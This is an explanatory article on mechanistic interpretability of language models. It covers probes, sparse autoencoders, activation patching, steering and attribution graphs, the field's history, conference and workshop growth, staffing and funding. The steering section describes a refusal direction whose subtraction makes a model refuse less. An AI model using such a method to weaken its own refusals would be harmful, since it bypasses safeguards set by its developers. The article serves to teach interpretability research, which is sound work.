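# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: the research community, its open resources and its value for safety

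## What does mechanistic interpretability study, and how?

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers record the numbers a model produces internally while it processes text, change some of them, and trace how they lead to the words the model outputs. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this work to trying to recover human-readable source code from a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions.

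Definitions of the field vary in strictness. Rai and colleagues include any work that describes a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field's value for safety, uses a stricter definition that requires researchers to work on internal parts of the model and to support causal claims by intervening on those parts. The difference matters because much useful work reads a model's internals without changing them.

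### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017.

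The computation starts with a lookup. A table called the embedding matrix holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, typically several thousand numbers long in a large model. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. All the numbers that the network computes while processing an input, in the stream or elsewhere, go by the name of activations. Each layer makes two additions:

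stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Since layers only ever add, the stream at the end equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything that the layers wrote along the way. As Barez and colleagues explain, this is what lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from individual parts. (Real models also rescale the stream before each reading, a step that such equations usually leave out.)

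Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three shorter lists from every token's stream: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, which gives one score per position. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the current token's stream. In the example, a head at the final word "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and so bring information about France to the position where the model predicts the next token.

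The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The classic function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged; many recent models use variants in which one number multiplies another. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Its input side is the pattern in the stream that activates it, and its output side is the list of numbers it adds to the stream when active.

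After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Anyone who has the weights, the learned numbers in all those matrices, can inspect every step of this procedure. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that developers know the mathematics of the trained network exactly, but not why those operations produce the behaviour they see. Training set the weights through many tiny adjustments, and no programmer documented what they do. A model with eight billion weights performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token. A list of them would be a complete and correct account of how the model produced "Paris", but it would not help anyone predict what the same model does with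 a prompt that nobody has tried. Researchers lack a much shorter description that a person can follow and that still matches what the network does.

### Features, neurons and circuits

The usual unit of such a description is the feature, a property of the input or of the model's processing that the model represents internally. Rai and colleagues give the example of the token "dog", from which a model may derive features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction among the activations, meaning a fixed list of numbers v whose dot product with the activation measures how strongly the feature is present, and that adding more of v to the activation strengthens the feature. Most of the standard tools rely on the assumption that features work this way, although Barez and colleagues list counterexamples.

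Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This makes them harder to interpret than neurons that each stand for one feature. In 2020 researchers described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, and they found many others like it.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. The hypothesis relies on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a high-dimensional space. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but it holds trillions if they may be up to ten degrees away from perpendicular. The number falls quickly with fewer dimensions or a smaller allowed deviation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding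 in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a claim that 100 dimensions can easily fit 100,000 vectors at 88 to 92 degrees to one another. This cannot be right, because the Welch bound implies that some pair among that many vectors must be more than five degrees away from perpendicular.

Features that share space interfere with each other, and how well they can share it depends on how often they occur together. Suppose a network has a single number to store two features in, f₁ and f₂, each usually zero and otherwise positive. It can store the difference, x = f₁ − f₂, and recover the two as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is absent, x is 0.8 and both readings are correct. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0.5, x is 0.3, and the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. Such errors hardly matter when the features are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,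 note that the share of the variance this ReLU readout leaves unexplained vanishes as the features become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variance unexplained. Storing a feature is therefore different from being able to read it back with a simple tool, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formalizes this distinction.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and it has been disputed since the autumn of 2026. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because perfectly perpendicular features also produce them when the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image-model examples. In *Returning to the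 Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output rather than at what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate view in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

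Besides the features a model represents, researchers study the circuits that compute one representation from another. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads, neurons or features, that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. The best-known case is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the passage "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the model has split the name into "D", "urs" and "ley" and must now produce "urs". The circuit needs two attention heads. The first, in an early layer, copies into each token's stream some information about the token just before it, so the stream at "urs" contains information about "D". The second, in a later layer, forms a query at the final "D" that matches this information, attends to "urs" and raises that token's score.

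### Reading activations

The simplest operation on a model's internals is to read them. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect some property. In its standard form it computes

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where x is the activation at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To build a probe for "this prompt concerns France", a researcher collects prompts with and without the property, runs the model on all of them, saves the activations, and fits w and b so that p comes out high for the first group and low for the second. Only accuracy on fresh prompts counts. The language model itself does not change at any point.

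A flexible enough classifier can fit nearly any labels, so researchers need a baseline to interpret a probe's accuracy. In one common check, they train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the difference is small, the real probe's accuracy reflects the classifier's flexibility more than the content of the activations. Deeper probes are more flexible, which is why researchers prefer linear ones like the one above.

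The logit lens needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The method multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to rank the vocabulary as candidates for the next token. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B, where C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. The lens works less well in early layers, which may arrange information in a form that does not fit the unembedding matrix. The tuned lens, a refinement, learns a correction for each layer, but it risks jumping ahead to the final answer and hiding the steps in between.

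### Decomposing activations

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has one entry per dictionary feature and is several times longer than x. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f gives its strength on this input. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b_enc and b_dec to minimise

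loss = (squared error between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

Squared error alone would not limit how many features the autoencoder uses. The second term adds a penalty proportional to total feature activity, with a coefficient λ that the researcher sets, so training favours explanations with few active features. With an activation of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary of 32,768 features, perhaps fifty entries of f would be non-zero on a given token. Penalising the number of non-zero entries would match the aim more directly, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without making f sparser, by shrinking every entry of f and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the columns. The penalty still reduces the strength of real features somewhat, so several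 newer designs drop it and keep only the k largest entries.

The method produces a set of numbered directions without names. To label one, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most and describes what they share. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the method to break a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, many of which were easier to describe than the neurons. An accurate reconstruction and a sensible label do not show that the model uses the feature, or that its computation divides into the same parts.

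### Intervening on activations

To find out what an activation does, researchers change it and let the rest of the computation run. In ablation, the bluntest method, they replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the model does on some task. The average is often the better choice because later layers may never receive a zero in normal operation, so a drop in performance may come from the unusual value rather than the missing information.

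Activation patching, a more precise method, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect and a number that measures the difference in behaviour. In this example, the prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and the number is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The following values are invented for illustration.

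| Run | Score of "Paris" minus score of "Rome" |
|---|---|
| Original prompt (France) | +4 |
| Altered prompt (Italy) | −3 |
| Altered prompt, with one activation copied from the original run | +2.5 |

The two prompts' scores differ by 7 points. Suppose that copying one activation, such as the residual stream at the country's name in a middle layer, moves the altered run from −3 to +2.5. The patch has restored 5.5 of the 7 points, or about 79% of the effect, and the model now gives "Paris" the higher probability on a prompt about Italy. Patching at the word "The" would leave the score at −3, because "The" comes before the country's name and its activations are the same in both runs. By repeating this for every layer and position, a researcher can map where the model carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

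The percentages do not have to add up to 100, because the same information passes through one layer after another and a patch at any of them can restore most of the effect. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the two original scores are close. The figure applies only to this pair of prompts and this measure; a different contrast, such as "capital" against "currency", would pick out other components. A finer version, path patching, tests a single connection in a circuit by replacing only what one component passes to one other.

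In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to find this vector, v, is to take the average activation on prompts that produce the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that do not. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues use refusal as their example. They describe a direction given by the difference between activations on requests that a model refuses and on requests that it fulfils. Adding this direction to the activations makes refusals more common, and subtracting it makes them less common. Researchers can use steering to control a model or to test whether a direction influences its behaviour, though the added vector may work through several features at once, including ones that play no part when the model refuses on its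 own.

### Tracing a computation

Patching examines one place at a time, and a researcher has to know which contrast to set up. An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Building one starts with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces an activation, while a transcoder uses a sparse set of features to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one.

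The researcher replaces the MLPs with these transcoders, keeps the model's attention and residual stream, and runs the prompt through this replacement model. Only a small part of the dictionary is active on any one prompt. The researcher then freezes the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from that run. With those fixed, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later feature's input is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the degree to which the vector it writes, once attention has carried it to the right position, lines up with the vector the later feature reads. Each product is an edge in the graph. In the running example, pruning the weak edges might leave a path from "France" and "capital" through a few intermediate features to the score of "Paris".

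Freezing attention means the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why a head put its weight where it did. The edges also describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so careful researchers change the same features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The nodes can be neurons instead of features from a learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly.

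### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A probe establishes a correlation between a model's activations and a set of labels, but this doesn't show that the model uses the labelled property. For example, a probe might recover almost without error whether the user writes British or American English, even if the spelling has no effect on the model's answer to a question about chemistry. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may not use it. Or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech.

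To get from correlation to causation, the researcher has to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

The model then continues from x′. If its performance on the task drops, the removed part mattered. (Removal may also take out something else that lies along w, so a control with a random direction is needed.) If performance doesn't drop, the result is ambiguous, because a network may hold the same information in several places and can use another copy. Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, the researcher patches along w, copying only that component from a prompt that has the property into a run on one that lacks it, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly.

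Shi and colleagues turn this into a scale of claims about a feature, from its presence in the activations at the bottom to an explanation of the network's computation at the top. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. To support a claim near the top, researchers have to intervene on the feature and measure a change in behaviour. The level of claim needed depends on the purpose. An alarm that flags suspicious conversations only needs a probe that reliably finds the information, while an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour has to know what the model uses to produce it.

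### Other ways of studying a model

Behavioural evaluation, the usual way to assess a language model, examines only the model's inputs and outputs. It is fast and inexpensive, needs no access to weights or activations, and is indispensable to developers. But different computations can produce the same answers, so of two models with equal test scores, one may use a method that works on new cases while the other uses a shortcut that fails on them. A finite set of questions also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because the prompt that would reveal it may not have been tried. Barez and colleagues see a case for internal methods in situations like these, but acknowledge that such methods require more computing and more of the researchers' time, make progress slower, and often explain only part of the mechanism.

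Another family of methods scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. Saliency maps do this by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel or word, and the widely used tools SHAP and LIME produce similar scores in other ways. On the running example, any of these would probably mark "France" and "capital". Such scores help researchers spot a model that relies on the wrong word, but they don't show at which layer the country's name gives rise to its capital, which heads carry the result to the end of the sentence, or whether the model would treat Italy the same way. Different methods can also give conflicting scores for the same prediction, and some produce scores that barely change when the model's weights do. Researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish their work from explanations of this sort. The two approaches overlap, though,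 because the same sensitivity calculation also works on internal activations. There it gives a quick approximation to patching, so researchers can screen thousands of connections before they test a few properly.

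## How fast has the field grown, and who works in it?

Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks decades before anyone called the work mechanistic interpretability. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over many units, and that some of those units come to encode features a person can recognise. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman studied a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries an internal state from each word to the next. He used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most, to track how that state changed with each word. Other researchers in the 1990s extracted finite-state machines, which are explicit tables of states and the transitions between them, from trained recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues compare today's circuit research with that work.

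Interest revived once deep networks began to work well. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the filters of AlexNet, a successful image classifier, had learned to respond to. Early layers responded to edges and later layers to increasingly complex patterns. Over the next two years other researchers examined neurons in recurrent language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

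Between 2016 and 2019 language researchers moved from hand inspection to probes, which test whether a layer's activations contain information such as syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. Many found that lower layers held information about nearby words. Critics soon showed that a badly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so researchers now ask for baselines such as the random-label check. The field gained its own workshop in 2018, when BlackboxNLP first met to discuss the analysis of language networks. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its conference, the main one on language processing.

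*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name "mechanistic interpretability" to computer vision, which led machine learning at the time. Papers at one large 2020 machine-learning conference referred to the main vision conference over three times as often as to any ACL conference. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, and researchers had begun to doubt them. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term to distinguish his own approach. In *Circuits*, a series of online articles published between March 2020 and April 2021, he and his colleagues tried to use the weights connecting an image classifier's neurons to explain what those neurons do.

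Several of the people involved then moved to Anthropic and began studying transformers. In 2021 they published the first explicit definition of the field, calling it an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, and in 2022 they described induction heads. Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer model in 2023, and by the middle of 2024 researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. The mathematics behind these autoencoders builds on work on sparse coding in the 1990s, before the field had its name.

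### The dispute over "mechanistic"

When the circuits researchers moved into language processing, others had already been studying the insides of language networks for about five years. The newcomers mostly overlooked this group, and the resulting quarrel still affects what "mechanistic" means and therefore what people count when they measure the field.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". Two are technical and roughly match the strict and loose definitions given earlier. The strict one requires evidence of causal mechanisms, and the loose one accepts any description of a model's internals. The other two are cultural. People may call a paper mechanistic because its authors belong to the community that formed around Olah's work and AI safety, or they may apply the word to all interpretability research on language models. A few specialists in causality want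 an even stricter standard, under which an explanation has to cover the complete path from input to output. The induction circuit would fail this standard because it does not explain how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern.

One argument for the cultural reading is that papers are hard to sort by method. A popular 2022 guide to the field by Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, described mechanistic work as something that "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, and avoided a strict technical definition. The guide listed activation patching as a mechanistic technique and credited it to a paper on editing facts in language models, but listed that paper as non-mechanistic. (Other researchers had already applied patching to neural networks in 2020.) The field's original contrast with saliency maps has also faded.

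The two communities differed in background and in where they published. Many newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, and joined because they believed that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until the middle of 2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety community opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Language researchers seldom read those forums, and many did not know that the other community existed.

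When the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, the older group objected that they were rediscovering known methods. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a prominent paper had ignored about five years of work on its subject, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another researcher joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the newcomers' reply that their detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour than earlier work had.

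Mechanistic interpretability is partly new and partly a continuation of earlier language research. Its tools have older origins. Steering vectors descend from arithmetic on word vectors, the logit lens is a kind of probe, and language researchers had used sparse codes since at least 2018. Circuits have a better claim to being new. Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, while the work on induction heads explained how two heads work together to produce a behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both published in the older tradition and write from its perspective, acknowledge this step. They still regard mechanistic research on language models as a continuation of the existing field, and they credit the newcomers with making it popular.

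The popularity of mechanistic interpretability then did much to settle the dispute. Saphra and Wiegreffe note, with some irony, that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and student societies that discuss AI risk offer free pizza. Many language researchers therefore began to call their own work mechanistic. The two groups still had different tastes, and the older one remained fond of linguistics and automata theory.

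The groups have been mixing at meetings since then. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in Vienna in July 2024. The organisers wrote on the event's page, ICML (2024), that industry and academia still had fairly separate threads of work, each with its own notation, and they put Saphra on the panel. Wiegreffe helped organise the next edition, according to the programme of NeurIPS (2025), another large machine-learning conference. Saphra and a researcher from Anthropic are both co-authors of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Mechanistic interpretability work also appears at BlackboxNLP, whose *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists 28 full papers, including a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

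### Papers at the main conferences

The history of the name affects any count of papers by keyword. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. The conferences were ACL, the vision conference CVPR, and the general machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used a program to pick out candidate phrases from each paper's title and, where available, its author-supplied keywords, by measuring how close each phrase was in meaning to the whole text. They then merged variants of the same term under one label.

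| Year | All accepted papers | Papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,121 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 27 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 100 | 0.51% |

The number of papers labelled as mechanistic interpretability rose 3.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. The conferences also accepted about 38% more papers overall, so the topic's share grew about 2.7-fold. In 2025 it accounted for roughly one accepted paper in 200, and all 100 papers appeared at three of the five conferences. Over the same period, papers labelled "reasoning" rose from 47 to 216, and those labelled "large language models" reached about 1,296.

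Some of the growth may be relabelling. If language researchers who once wrote "analysis" or "probing" in their titles now write "mechanistic interpretability", as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, the keyword count rises even though people are studying the same things. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it can only inflate the count, so this kind of research has probably grown somewhat more slowly than the table shows.

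Khanbayov and Kurban also expect the topic to reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but there is little evidence for this figure. They flag a topic as about to surge if it is recent, has grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, appears at three or more of the conferences and is neither tiny nor already large. To test this rule, they fixed it using data up to 2021, applied it to topics as they stood in 2022 and checked what followed. Of the 71 topics it flagged, 19 went on to surge. Many of the other 52 were growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off. The rule missed 11 of the 30 topics that surged, including "interpretability" itself, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to count as recent.

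The threshold for a surge was also low, at three times as many papers as in 2022. The five conferences together accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could reach the threshold by raising its share of the total by about a third. A flag on mechanistic interpretability therefore means that it resembles topics of which about a quarter later surged. The range of 300 to 500 is the two researchers' own judgement about how demand for understanding large models will change.

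Another count, from 2026, used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of keywords to classify papers by title and abstract. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety of advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, then assigned each of these to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest subject with 657 papers (28% of the safety total), ahead of alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Adversarial robustness led in the early years, but interpretability overtook it in 2023.

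Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. More than 90% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so a large share of the 657 interpretability papers is probably recent too, but the published summary does not break those down by year.

One count found 140 mechanistic interpretability papers in three years, and another found 657 interpretability papers in eight. The extra years explain part of the gap, and 2026 was a big year, but the different definitions explain more. Someone reading abstracts would classify a paper that trains a sparse autoencoder or builds a probe for deception as interpretability, whatever its authors call it. The keyword count includes that paper only if the program uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for it. If interpretability had its average 28% share of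 the 744 safety papers in 2025, it accounted for about 210 papers at three conferences, compared with 100 under the keyword label at five.

In other respects the classification is narrower. It leaves out ACL, where much of the older community publishes, and it counts an interpretability paper only if the paper is first classed as safety research. A study of how a model adds two numbers might be classed under general capabilities, and much work on explaining predictions is classed under reliability and explainable AI. The classifier's builders call that boundary fuzzy. Each count therefore includes papers that the other leaves out. The underlying collections of papers explain little of the difference, since the two counts' figures for papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025 differ by no more than about 1%.

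Both also leave out work that never appears at a main conference. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, and forum posts, preprints and workshop papers are common throughout the field.

### Workshop submissions

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has met three times, has grown even faster. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the 2026 programme chairs, reports 143 submissions for Vienna in 2024, 320 for NeurIPS 2025 and 801 for ICML 2026 in Seoul. The last increase took only seven months. Organisers accepted 93 papers in 2024. In 2026, more papers met the standard than would fit in the roughly 200 poster places the conference provided, so the organisers created a category of virtual posters for the rest.

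Attendance also suggests that the field has grown. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put the workshop's audience at NeurIPS 2025 at over 600 in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the third edition. The organisers had to compete for their place at ICML 2026, which received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and chose 44 (ICML, 2026). Smaller meetings have also appeared, such as the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, which held its second edition at Northeastern University in Boston (NEMI, 2025).

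Submissions rose from 143 to 801, but the amount of research did not necessarily grow 5.6-fold, because the workshop's rules also changed. In 2024 the workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The 2026 call, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed papers accepted at the ICML main conference and papers under review at NeurIPS. Some of the 801 submissions therefore also appear in the conference counts above, and some could not have entered under the 2024 rules.

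AI tools are the other complication. A person can now give a coding agent a research prompt, and the agent will run the experiments and produce something that looks like a paper. Arditi and colleagues, all specialists in the subject, report reading some abstracts three times and still not knowing what they were about. They ran every submission and review through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and found more of it with each edition. Papers with a single author rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and papers whose first author had more than one first-author submission rose from 6% to 19%. One person was first author on six. Both kinds of submission had more AI-written text than the average paper.

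Pangram's score depends only on writing style, so a paper with a high score may still report sound experiments by someone who wanted help with English. The outcomes still suggest that heavy use of AI goes with weak work. More than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while rejected papers had the most text flagged. The chairs turned away 59 submissions before review because they had incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly invented references.

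Arditi and colleagues do not try to separate the causes of the growth, so it is unclear how much of it would disappear without these papers. By a rough calculation from their percentages, papers with two or more authors increased more than fourfold, from about 130 to about 610. The growth therefore does not depend on people working alone with an AI system, but multi-author papers can also be AI-written.

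Almost all workshop reviews in 2024 looked human-written, but in 2026 the detector flagged half as at least partly AI-generated and 17% as entirely AI-generated. Reviews that looked AI-generated also gave higher scores to papers that looked AI-generated, with an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from reviews that looked human-written. Among 24 such papers that received both kinds of review, the AI-looking reviews scored the same paper 1.38 points higher. Workshop acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it was two years earlier, and the number of accepted papers is a weaker measure of progress.

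### People

Headcounts are harder to find than paper counts. The most detailed public list, from September 2025, covers 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and gives an estimate of each one's staff in full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). The estimates add up to 645, including 620 at organisations that were still active. The same compiler estimated the total for technical AI safety at about 300 in 2022, so the workforce roughly doubled in three years.

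Each organisation on the list has one label, and ten of them have the label "interpretability". Their rows add up to 122 full-time equivalents:

| Organisation | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
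| Simplex | 2 |

The figure of 122 almost certainly underestimates how many people worked on interpretability in 2025. Google DeepMind had one of the best-known teams in the field, but its 30 people are counted under miscellaneous safety research. OpenAI's 15 and the five at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, are counted under language-model safety. Most academics are not counted at all. The figure may include too many people from Anthropic, however, because a single label assigns all 40 to interpretability even if some of them did other safety work.

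Readers of the list raised broader objections. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, wrote that it counts people at organisations that describe themselves as AI safety organisations rather than people who do safety research, which many academics do without the label. He also noted that Chinese groups were largely absent, and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another reader thought that dozens of organisations were missing. The compiler, who had found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool and then estimated staff from their websites, agreed that the total is best read as a proxy. The table also mistakenly lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another, which affects the overall total but not the 122.

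More than 600 people attended the NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, about five times the number counted in the interpretability rows three months earlier, which gives a sense of the undercount. Some were probably visitors from other fields, and a student who spends a fifth of the year on the subject adds only 0.2 to a total of full-time equivalents. Even so, most people who follow the research closely enough to spend a day on it evidently work at places those rows don't cover.

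The 2026 classification of conference papers supports this for AI safety as a whole. It searched the full text of the safety papers for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed link. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had one, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. The dedicated organisations publish more every year, but everyone else's output has grown much faster.

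Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019. The search also undercounts links, because it covers only the listed organisations, the affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements. It would miss, for example, a mentor thanked in an appendix. But it would have to miss a very large number of links to reverse the result for 2026. The figures cover all safety research, and nobody has published the same breakdown for interpretability alone. The pattern is probably at least as strong there, because university language researchers were doing interpretability work before the safety organisations took it up.

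### Employers and funders

AI companies employ the largest specialised teams. Anthropic's grew out of Olah's circuits group and led much of the research on sparse autoencoders. Nanda, of Google DeepMind's team, helped to establish the academic workshop and co-organised its first two editions. Both teams have lately turned from complete reverse engineering to nearer-term safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced the change for Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) did so for Anthropic. Company researchers also contribute to papers led by others. Google DeepMind is listed as an affiliation on 107 of the safety papers in the 2026 classification but led only 42; OpenAI is listed on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

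Much of the rest of the field works at universities. Five of the seven organisers of the 2024 workshop listed a university affiliation (Oxford, Tel Aviv, Berkeley or MIT). The survey by Barez and colleagues has authors at more than a dozen universities and research institutes, as well as at Anthropic, EleutherAI and the company Martian. People without an institution have also made important contributions, such as the logit lens, which a blogger proposed. The MATS training programme pairs newcomers with experienced mentors and has been an important way into the field for people from outside machine learning. One of its 2024 participants later co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

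A commercial sector has formed since 2024, and Goodfire is by far its largest firm. The San Francisco company raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, in a round led by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. The company later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion from B Capital, Salesforce Ventures, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates that round to 5 February 2026.

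Investors on that scale expect a product, and Goodfire sells a platform for inspecting, modifying and monitoring models. It also offers to find new science in models trained on biological data. It names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, among its partners. The company reports that it halved a language model's rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability during training, and that it identified a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the internals of a biological model. Part of the money invested in interpretability therefore backs better products and biological research, with safety as one use among several.

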